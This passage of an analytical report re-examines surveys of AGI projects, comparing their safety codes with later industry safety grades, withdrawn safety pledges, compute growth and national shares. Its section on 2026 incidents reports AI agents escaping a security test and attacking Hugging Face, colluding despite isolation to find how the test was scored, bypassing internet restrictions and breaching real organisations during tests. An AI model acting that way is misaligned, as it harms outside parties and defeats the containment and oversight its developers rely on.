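Companies did take a visible position of some kind more often than academic projects. The researchers found one for 23 of the 42 corporate projects and 5 of the 13 academic ones. Some of the apparent difference in engagement may come from how much suitable text each kind of institution publishes. Start-ups have customers and investors to reassure, so their websites tend to include a page about their mission and values, while university projects' sites are more likely to consist of papers and code.

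The 2017 claim is no better supported by the recoded figures for that year. The 2020 report notes which codes had changed, so 12 of the 13 active projects in the original set of 45 can be identified. Five were wholly or partly academic (AERA, FLOWERS, Leabra, LIDA and NARS) and three were corporate (DeepMind, GoodAI and Susaro). OpenAI was then a nonprofit. Even if the unidentified project was a company, 4 of 17 corporate projects (24 per cent) were active, compared with 5 of 20 academic ones (25 per cent).

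Including projects with moderate safety engagement gives companies a clearer lead in 2017, probably 7 or 8 of 17 against 5 or 6 of 20. Chance alone would produce a corporate lead at least as large as the largest gap these counts allow about 15 per cent of the time, so the lead is weak evidence at most. It had shrunk by 2020, when there were more projects to count.

### What earned a project its code

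The codes look more alike than the evidence for them. Here are some examples from the 2020 entries.

| Project | Code | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| GoodAI | Active | A dedicated safety team with a named leader |
| NARS | Active | Papers on keeping the system's goals under control |
| Cyc | Active | A partner company's claim that the software explains its conclusions |
| Cognitive Science & Solutions | Active | The words "Trustworthy AI" on its website |
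| Mauhn | Moderate | A stated focus on "ethics and safety" |
| Monad | Moderate | Its founder's view that a properly made AGI needs no safety work |
| CommAI | Moderate | Facebook's membership of an industry body concerned with AI safety |
| Microsoft Research AI | Unspecified | Safety research on aircraft, which the coders judged too narrow |

Explainable reasoning could help people control an AGI by letting them check why it had reached a conclusion. But Cyc's customers would have wanted that anyway, and the cited text promoted a product. It seems inconsistent to count the word "trustworthy" as evidence of a dedicated effort but not Mauhn's motto about safety.

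Facebook and Microsoft show a similar inconsistency. Both were founding members of the Partnership on AI, the industry body mentioned in CommAI's entry. The survey cited Microsoft's membership in coding its subsidiary Maluuba as moderate, but it coded Microsoft's main AI laboratory as unspecified. Facebook's record was also mixed. Mark Zuckerberg made dismissive comments about AI safety in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Under the survey's rules, CommAI would still have been coded as moderate if those comments had been included.

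Of the 18 active projects, 8 had a safety team, a research paper on safety or a joint safety project cited in their entries. The other 10 qualified through statements about their own designs or intentions. Of the 8, four were purely academic and only two, DeepMind and GoodAI, were purely corporate. This stricter test was met by 31 per cent of university projects and 5 per cent of company projects, and chance would produce an academic lead that large only about 2 per cent of the time. The test favours academics, because publishing papers is part of their job. Still, the result suggests that the surveys' main finding about who engaged with safety depended on treating statements and research as equivalent.

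For DeepMind and OpenAI, the researchers relied on both. Each company's website promised safe AI, and the two companies had published a joint study in 2017 on teaching a system what people want. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the AI then practised until its behaviour scored well by those predictions. The method let people teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to specify exactly.

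This was real safety research by capable people, and it also turned out to be commercially useful. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make its language models, including the one behind ChatGPT, follow instructions. So even good evidence that a company did safety work did not show that it would give something up for safety.

The study was also evidence about the particular people who wrote it. Three of its six authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. All three had left by early 2021, within months of the survey's publication, and two of them helped to start Anthropic. OpenAI kept its mission statement, and the survey would have classified it the same way after they left.

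A fuller measure would have recorded how many people worked on safety, what they could spend and whether they could stop a release. Some of that was known. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an essay on spending up to 2017, reported that industry had invested more during 2016, especially at DeepMind, and that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and universities. It warned that high salaries made the growth in spending look bigger than the growth in useful work.

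By 2023 there was wide agreement on what else to look for. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, announced in *New Survey* that the 51 experts in the survey of 50 practices mentioned earlier had largely agreed. The practices included assessing risks before release, letting outsiders audit the company, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Someone with enough access can check whether a company does these things without relying on the wording of its website.

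### The order in later gradings

The closest thing to such a check is an index that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has published since 2024. A panel of AI academics and governance specialists gives companies letter grades. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the latest edition used public data and information from the companies to grade nine developers in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

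The table combines the grades reported by Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) with the survey's codes.

| Developer | Survey code in 2020 | Rank in summer 2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not yet exist | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Active | 2 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Active | 3 | C |
| Meta | Moderate, for CommAI | 4 | Below C, above F |
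| Alibaba and Z.ai | Not on the list | 5 and 6 | Below C, above F |
| xAI | Did not yet exist | 7 | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not yet exist | 8 | F |
| Mistral | Did not yet exist | 9 | F |
| Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent | Unspecified | Not graded | None |

As far as anyone can test it, the survey's order still holds. The two active companies finished above Meta, the moderate one, as they had in the earlier editions. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that Meta was the only one of six companies to fail in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta came sixth of eight in December 2025.

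But with only three companies to compare, Meta had a one in three chance of coming last by luck, and repeated gradings of the same companies are not independent tests. The survey gave OpenAI and DeepMind the same code, so it could not rank one above the other. A bigger limitation is that Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, the three companies it coded as unspecified, have no grades. Grades would have shown whether "unspecified" meant that a company neglected safety or only that it said nothing about it.

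The grades have some of the survey's weaknesses. For the December 2025 edition, only five of the eight companies answered the institute's questions, so the reviewers judged the other three from public material. A company that publishes a lot about its safety work is likely to do better in both exercises. The institute also has its own position on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

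But the reviewers looked at much more than mission statements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests on its models and worked with a wider range of outside testers, neither of which the survey could record.

Even the highest-ranked companies in the index did poorly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI and is the area closest to what the surveys coded. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D in this area, as The Independent reported, and five of the eight, including Meta, got an F. The companies that the survey coded "active" later did better than Meta, but a reader could easily have taken the code to mean that they were handling the problem adequately.

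Judging by the later entrants, stated concern seems to be a poor guide. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and helped found OpenAI partly for that reason, so a coder applying the survey's rules to xAI in 2023 would have found plenty of his statements to cite. Yet xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions, while Meta, whose chief executive had played down the danger in 2017, rose from sixth to fourth.

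Nor did having founders from OpenAI or DeepMind guarantee much, since Anthropic finished first and Mistral last.

### Frameworks, departures and withdrawn promises

Grades are opinions, so it helps to look at what the companies did. A reasonable place to start is their safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which model abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them.

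Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to publish one. Meta and Microsoft were among the sixteen and published theirs in February 2025. Baidu and Tencent did not sign. Of the six developers the survey had listed, the two it coded as active on safety published frameworks before the Seoul promise, and the other four did so afterward or not at all. This is probably the best evidence that the survey's codes reflected real differences in safety engagement.

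Publishing a framework is now weaker evidence that a developer cares about safety, because California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026.

Google and Microsoft have both skipped safety steps they had chosen for themselves. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, and sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul promise. Microsoft had set up a board with OpenAI to approve major releases, but in 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Neither lapse is known to have hurt anyone.

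OpenAI is the clearest case of a company giving safety fewer resources than it promised. In July 2023 it created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

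Leike went to Anthropic. More safety staff left OpenAI that year, including Miles Brundage, whose team had advised on the company's readiness for AGI. OpenAI still employed many safety researchers and would have kept its active code, because under the 2020 rules it would have lost that code only by dropping its dedicated safety work altogether.

A promise to pause development is the commitment most likely to cost a company money. According to Axios, the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises of this kind.

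Anthropic's change was the most surprising because its policy had been the model for the others. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a version built around published safety plans and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

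There is a fair argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may achieve little, as in the University of Chicago model. Outsiders may also learn more from the new reports than they did from the old promise. But the promise was meant for exactly the times when stopping would hurt the company, as it would in a close race. Anthropic came first in the index five months later, so the reviewers evidently thought its other practices made up for the loss of the promise, or that its rivals were worse.

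Companies also backed away from promises about military work. Researchers at DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2020 survey noted this in DeepMind's entry. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. The institute's reviewers regarded this as an emerging harm. Some people think democratic governments should have the best AI available for defence, so these reversals are weaker evidence of declining safety than a withdrawn promise to pause. But they do show that a public statement from 2018 was little help in predicting a company's policies in 2026.

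### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that those who joined in seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

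According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported a wider pause covering OpenAI's most capable models.

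A week later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

This looks like a bad record for a company the survey had coded as active on safety, since it could not keep its agents inside a test in July and had a related failure two months later. Anthropic, which had the best grade in the index, had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

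A defender of the survey could reply that companies which care about safety are the most likely to look for such failures, admit them and stop. This reply has some merit. OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own. Shelving a finished model is expensive for a company that depends on rapid revenue growth. Anthropic halted its outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company with no safety staff would be unlikely to do all of that.

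OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence for the reply than its pauses. Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack, and investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI anyway. SB 53 also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state of California, so the law would have led to some disclosure. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence because it covered older incidents, although it came only after OpenAI's case had made the subject hard to avoid.

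A company without an active code also reported holding back a model. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The 2020 survey had coded Meta as only moderate, and its grades had been poor until the summer of 2026. Public alarm after the July attack may explain these decisions as well as the companies' beliefs in 2020 do.

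It would be a mistake to compare companies by their number of incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable agents and test them for dangerous skills, which gives them more chances to fail and to notice failures. DeepSeek and Mistral have announced no comparable incidents, but reviewers gave both companies failing grades for safety, so the lack of reports is not very reassuring. It may mean that their agents behaved safely, that the agents were not capable enough to cause such incidents, or that nobody was checking.

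The reply is most convincing about what happens after a failure. Both companies had people who could investigate an incident and managers who were willing to stop work because of it, and early engagement may have contributed to that. But each of OpenAI's pauses came after an agent had got past its restrictions, and Anthropic found its earliest breaches months after they happened. Such responses would come too late to stop a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it escaped.

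## What the surveys missed about scale and computing power

OpenAI could train the agents that attacked Hugging Face partly because it had more computing power than all but a few organisations could afford. Neither GCRI survey recorded how much computing power a project had. The closest measure was project size, which Fitzgerald and colleagues used as a rough proxy for a project's ability to build AGI.

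### Staff as a stand-in for ability

Fitzgerald and colleagues said a project's ability might depend partly on computing power, but they didn't list it with staff and funding as a sign of size. They thought size was also worth recording for its own sake, because a big project attracts researchers who might have worked elsewhere and has more influence when it lobbies politicians.

The top size category started at about 50 full-time staff. Press reports from 2020 put OpenAI at roughly 120 people and DeepMind at around 1,000, and both counted as large, as did Blue Brain, the Swiss project simulating a mouse brain. Finer bands would not have solved the problem, because they would have ranked DeepMind far above OpenAI in the year OpenAI trained the most capable language model yet.

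Baum classed Blue Brain as medium-large in 2017. It moved up to large, the top category, in the 2020 survey only because that survey used fixed size bands. All ten changes to size codes between the surveys came from the new rules, so the researchers did not record any project as having grown or shrunk. OpenAI was already in the top category in 2017, so the size codes could not show its later growth.

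Recording whether a project had a supercomputer would not have distinguished Blue Brain from OpenAI either. According to Blue Brain's entry, IBM researchers helped install a Blue Gene supercomputer. Blue Brain used its machine to simulate brain cells, whereas OpenAI used its machines to train models.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, would have been a better measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of training runs since 2012, recommends it because it is more likely than chip speed or the capacity of the biggest data centre to track the power of the best models.

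### "Modest computing resources"

In their review of policy ideas, Fitzgerald and colleagues stated as fact that AGI could come from anywhere able to attract enough research talent and "assemble modest computing resources". They used this statement to introduce Grant Wilson's proposal for an international treaty and to explain why dangerous work might move to countries without rules. They gave no source for the claim about computing. Much of the report's text comes from the 2017 survey, so the sentence may be older than 2020.

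It was a reasonable thing to write in 2017. OpenAI estimated the following year that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, which a medium-sized company could afford. Its analysis also lists important research that needed very little computing. One example is Google's transformer paper, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations every second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.)

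Nobody knew how much computing AGI would need, and nobody knows now. A better method might need much less than current ones.

Elsewhere in the report, though, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that the largest projects had "extensive financial and computational resources", and that a few projects might account for much of the progress towards AGI. They did not discuss why the leading projects were spending so much on computing if modest resources were enough.

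### What was public by September 2020

By the time the team had collected most of its data, several strong hints had been published that computing power was becoming more important.

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000 times. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of progress in computer chips, would have given an increase of only 7 times. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

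OpenAI expected cost and physics to slow this growth eventually, but thought no one should be confident that it would stop soon. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that computing use had doubled only about every two years until 2012.

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talented staff and AI supercomputers. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited this announcement, but only as evidence of OpenAI's legal form and its need for more funding.

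Microsoft invested its $1 billion in OpenAI that July. According to the survey's entry on OpenAI, the purpose was to develop AGI by eventually scaling up Microsoft's Azure, which rents out computing power over the internet. This was probably the most useful information in the entry for predicting what OpenAI would do next, but none of the survey's seven attributes covered it. The coders listed Microsoft as a partner institution, the same label they gave universities that lent a few researchers to another group's project.

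In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, the kind developers use to train AI models. Microsoft said the machine was among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers in the world. OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3 the same month.

### The scaling law

OpenAI also had a reason to expect that larger training runs would produce better models. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, or how badly it predicted the next piece of text.

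They found that loss fell smoothly as developers used larger models, more text and more computing. For computing, they reported a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Each time a developer multiplies the computing by the same factor, the loss falls by the same percentage. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. The formula applies only if the developer divides the computing sensibly between a larger model and more training.

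Those were small returns for a lot of money, but they were unusually predictable. A developer could train a few small models, extend the trend line, and estimate how well a much more expensive model would predict text before paying for it. Developers could not use the law to predict which new abilities would come with a lower loss.

GPT-3, the first big test, had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a network of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

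GPT-3's loss was close to what the earlier trend predicted. The model could also attempt tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. If a user gave it a few examples of translations, simple sums or questions with answers, it could often continue the pattern.

### From GPT to Grok-3

The table shows how training compute grew across well-known language models. The figures for the first and third models are derived from information OpenAI published. The estimates for the last two come from *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs. OpenAI did not publish enough about GPT-2 for an exact calculation, and outside estimates differ by a factor of two or three. The ratios were calculated for this report.

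| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 2 × 10²¹ | About 25 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 150 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 70 times |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | About 20 times |

Grok-3 used more than 5 million times as much computing power as GPT. Some estimates for GPT are several times lower than the one in the table, which would make the ratio even larger.

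Newer models have probably gone further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 would give roughly 3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and no leading developer has published a figure that would confirm it.

### Whether there was "little change"

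One of the 2020 survey's two main findings was that, after allowing for its better search, there had been "little change" in AGI research since 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues based this on seven attributes, and it is true of those attributes. For example, there were four large projects and two medium-large ones in both 2017 and 2020.

During the same period, OpenAI went from having no GPT model to having GPT-3. The training compute of its language models grew nearly 3,800-fold between June 2018 and May 2020. All of that growth fell within the three-year window that the researchers used to decide whether a project was active in 2020.

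The finding was less wrong than it might seem, because language models were only one kind of AI, and the record for computing power used to train a model of any kind had hardly risen. In 2017, DeepMind had trained two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, to play the board game Go. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, they were the first models trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so DeepMind needed computing power to produce millions of games as well as to learn from them.

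GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three, so GPT-3 may not have set a new record. If computing had continued to double every 3.4 months, the record would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two systems.

Even OpenAI's own record for the computation used to train a system rose much less than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In 2019, OpenAI reported on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI Five used 6.7 × 10²² operations and 1,536 chips. GPT-3 used about five times as many operations.

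A survey that recorded the computing used in each project's largest training run might therefore have supported the finding of little change. The more important change was in what developers used their computing for. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas GPT-3 could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. The researchers defined AGI by the range of domains across which a system could reason, so they needed to notice this change. To show it, they would have had to record the purpose of each large run as well as the amount of computing it used.

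The shift away from games was nearly complete within a few years. Epoch AI found no game-playing models on this scale after AlphaGo Zero, and its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reports that 198 of the 221 large models it had identified were language models. It also shows that few developers had reached this scale at the time of the GCRI surveys. Only two models had passed 10²³ operations in 2017 and five by 2020, but 127 were known to have done so by 2024.

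### Computing power in 2026

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI, which was among the world's five most powerful in 2020, had 10,000 graphics chips. If these were V100s, the older Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, they would equal about 1,300 H100s, and Colossus 2 would have more than 1,000 times their capacity. Meta's Hyperion site should be more than twice as large as Colossus 2 by January 2028.

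Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity, spread over many sites, grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 capacity took 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

Spending has grown to match. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, five times Microsoft's entire 2019 investment in the company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion or so in capital spending for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the computing it buys will serve customers rather than train new models.

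These figures are incomplete. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides its $5 billion between experiments and training the models it releases. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

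OpenAI included GPT-3's training compute in its 2020 paper, so a survey team could have filled in a compute column for the leading developer more easily that year than it could today.

### The case for leaving computing power out

Few experts in 2020 thought it was settled that more computing would lead to AGI. That August, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 had very little grasp of the physical and social world, and that training it on more text would not fix this. OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model did poorly on some comprehension tests, and warned that learning to predict text might eventually reach its limits. DeepMind showed in 2022 that the scaling law's practical advice was also mistaken, because developers who followed it were building models that were too large and training them on too little text.

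In 2017, DeepMind used a record amount of computing to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that only played Go. A ranking of that year's systems by training compute would have put AlphaGo Zero at the top and the transformer paper near the bottom, although the transformer turned out to matter far more to general-purpose AI. GPT-3, which used the transformer design, took about 41,000 times as much computing as the experiments in that paper.

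More recent evidence also shows that computing power isn't the only thing that matters. Grok-3 used about 20 times as much computing power as GPT-4, but xAI has never set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The strongest objection to recording computing power may be practical. GCRI's researchers had to code 72 projects from public information, and most of the projects had published nothing about their computing. Many were one-person efforts with no large training run to report. A computing column would have been blank for perhaps 60 of the 72 and would have looked odd beside attributes such as nationality, which the team could fill in for all but two.

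Fitzgerald and colleagues also gave some of the right advice without any data on computing power. They suggested that policymakers focus on the larger projects.

These are good reasons not to make computing power the survey's main measure, but weaker reasons to leave it out altogether. The researchers coded the military connections of 61 projects as "unspecified", so they were willing to include an attribute that was mostly blank. They could also have recorded computing power without believing in scaling, just as they could list Blue Brain without believing in brain simulation. OpenAI and Microsoft were spending a great deal of money on scaling, which was worth recording whether or not the idea was right.

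### What a compute column would have changed

Models that developers had announced by September 2020 give a rough version of the missing column. The figures for Microsoft and Facebook are company-wide because the projects the survey listed, Microsoft Research AI and CommAI, did not produce the models shown.

| Organisation | Size code in 2020 | A large training run by September 2020 | Training compute (FLOP) |
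|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepMind | Large | AlphaGo Zero | About 2 × 10²³ |
| Google Brain | Not listed | Meena, a chatbot | About 10²³ |
| Microsoft | Medium-large | Turing-NLG, a language model | About 1.6 × 10²² |
| Facebook | Medium | RoBERTa Large, a language model | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Blue Brain | Large | None known | – |
| Human Brain Project | Large | None known | – |

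The RoBERTa figure comes from Epoch AI. The Turing-NLG figure was calculated for this report from Microsoft's published training settings, using the same formula as for GPT-3.

A column for computing power would have put OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain at the top, each with roughly six or more times as much computing as Microsoft or Facebook. It would also have separated OpenAI and DeepMind from the two brain simulations without requiring readers to guess that corporate ownership mattered, a better result than size gave. But DeepMind and OpenAI were already prominent on the list, and Google Brain would still have been missing because the rule for inclusion left out most deep learning. The column could not have identified Anthropic, which had not yet trained anything.

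Attention to computing power would have changed the policy advice. If AGI needs only talent and modest computing, a treaty has to cover nearly every country, because a dangerous project could move anywhere. If it needs supercomputers, far fewer developers are possible, and governments can also watch the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. Microsoft would then have been important as OpenAI's supplier, regardless of its own research. The surveys contained no advice for policymakers about such suppliers.

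Governments later used training compute as a legal test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A regulator can apply such a rule without deciding whether a company is trying to build AGI. However, the thresholds go out of date quickly. Training GPT-3 took only about 3 per cent of the operations in the European threshold.

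The column might also have led to advice about universities beyond safety training and review boards. OpenAI had suggested that governments consider spending more on academic AI research because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. Without that money, academics would find it harder to study the most powerful systems and their safety.

Finally, figures on computing would have given GCRI a reason to repeat the survey sooner. It waited three years between the first survey and the second, which seemed reasonable for a field where the number of projects rose from 70 to 72. At the rate *AI and compute* reported, the largest training runs would have grown about 1,500-fold in that time. Even at the slower rate since 2020, they would grow about 125-fold in three years, so a list of the most powerful projects could be badly out of date before the next edition.

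## Countries, governments, open code and the expected race

Few countries have the chips, electricity and money to train models on that scale. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered geography one of the more hopeful parts of their 2020 results. Most AGI projects were in the United States or allied countries, and no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. They worried more about open-source code, which could let people work on AGI anywhere. On balance, they thought the world might be able to avoid a dangerous race.

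### Where the projects were and where the leaders are

The table compares the lead countries of the 72 projects with the home countries of the sixteen developers on the broad list of later leaders. The shares were calculated for this report.

| Country | 2020 set (72 projects) | Later leaders (16 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 (44%) | 7 (44%) |
| China | 5 (7%) | 8 (50%) |
| Other countries | 33 (46%) | 1 (6%) |
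| No location found | 2 (3%) | 0 |

Google counts as American here, though the survey's own rule would make Google DeepMind British.

The American share matches by coincidence, but the differences in the other rows are real. Twenty-one countries besides the United States and China led projects in 2020, but France is the only other country with a developer on the later list. China led one in fourteen of the 2020 projects and has half of the developers on the later list.

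GCRI suggested in 2017 that the concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries could simplify policymaking. That still holds for the best models, because American companies own all three developers that have set records since 2023, but not for the wider group of sixteen, because an agreement between the United States and its allies would leave out eight of them.

The claim about allies was also a little too strong in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that policy made by the United States and its allies could cover all the larger projects, but two of the four largest were in Switzerland, which is neutral. (In the sentence before, they had written "most of the larger projects", which was right.)

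How much the missing Chinese developers matter depends on how far behind they are. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, but Epoch AI put the maximum at 14 months. More recently, the gap was about six months, based on scores that Epoch AI published in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 on the capabilities index, and the first American model to score that high was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.4 in November 2025. Both scores have wide margins of error.

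Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). That doesn't necessarily conflict with a gap of six months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Percentages can also mislead. On Epoch AI's scale, Qwen3.7-Max scored 5 per cent less than GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model at the time, but that percentage has no particular meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The gap in months is easier to interpret, and six months is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

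### What "cooperative" meant

Six of the nine projects with a presence in China also involved the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this to suggest a relationship "more cooperative than competitive".

The entries support this less strongly than the count does. China led five of the nine projects and was a partner in the other four. Three of the five it led (the China Brain Project, the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence and He4o, a project on GitHub) had no partner country. The six that involved the United States must therefore be the other two that China led, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab, and the four in which China was a partner.

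One of those four was AIBrain, a company that started in Seoul, expanded to Palo Alto in 2012 and opened in Shenzhen in 2017. The survey counted a country as a partner even if a company had only a satellite office there. Baidu and Tencent both had research laboratories on the American west coast, which probably explains their codes too. A company may open an office abroad to hire its rivals' researchers, so these links are weak evidence about whether the two countries would cooperate on AGI. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China despite such links.

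(The report also says that China was a partner in four projects in 2020, "a decrease from 3" in 2017. One of the numbers or the word must be wrong.)

### How much the English-only searches hid

Six Chinese companies that came to lead frontier AI have no entry in the survey. Zhipu is the only one that the team probably missed by searching only in English.

Another group, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), was arguably a bigger omission from the 72 projects. This nonprofit research institute opened in November 2018 with support from China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage because the model used only some of its parameters at a time. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, had also helped found Zhipu.

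Language can't fully explain BAAI's absence. In May 2019 it published principles in English that encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence and called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", so an English search could have found them. BAAI might still not have qualified, because it started the Wu Dao project only in the autumn of 2020, as the survey team was finishing its data collection.

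The team also had some help with China from Brian Tse, Yawen Duan and Kwan Yee Ng, who have all worked on AI safety there and commented on drafts. Searching in Chinese would probably have added a few projects and might have found Zhipu, but it could not have found DeepSeek or Moonshot AI three years before they started.

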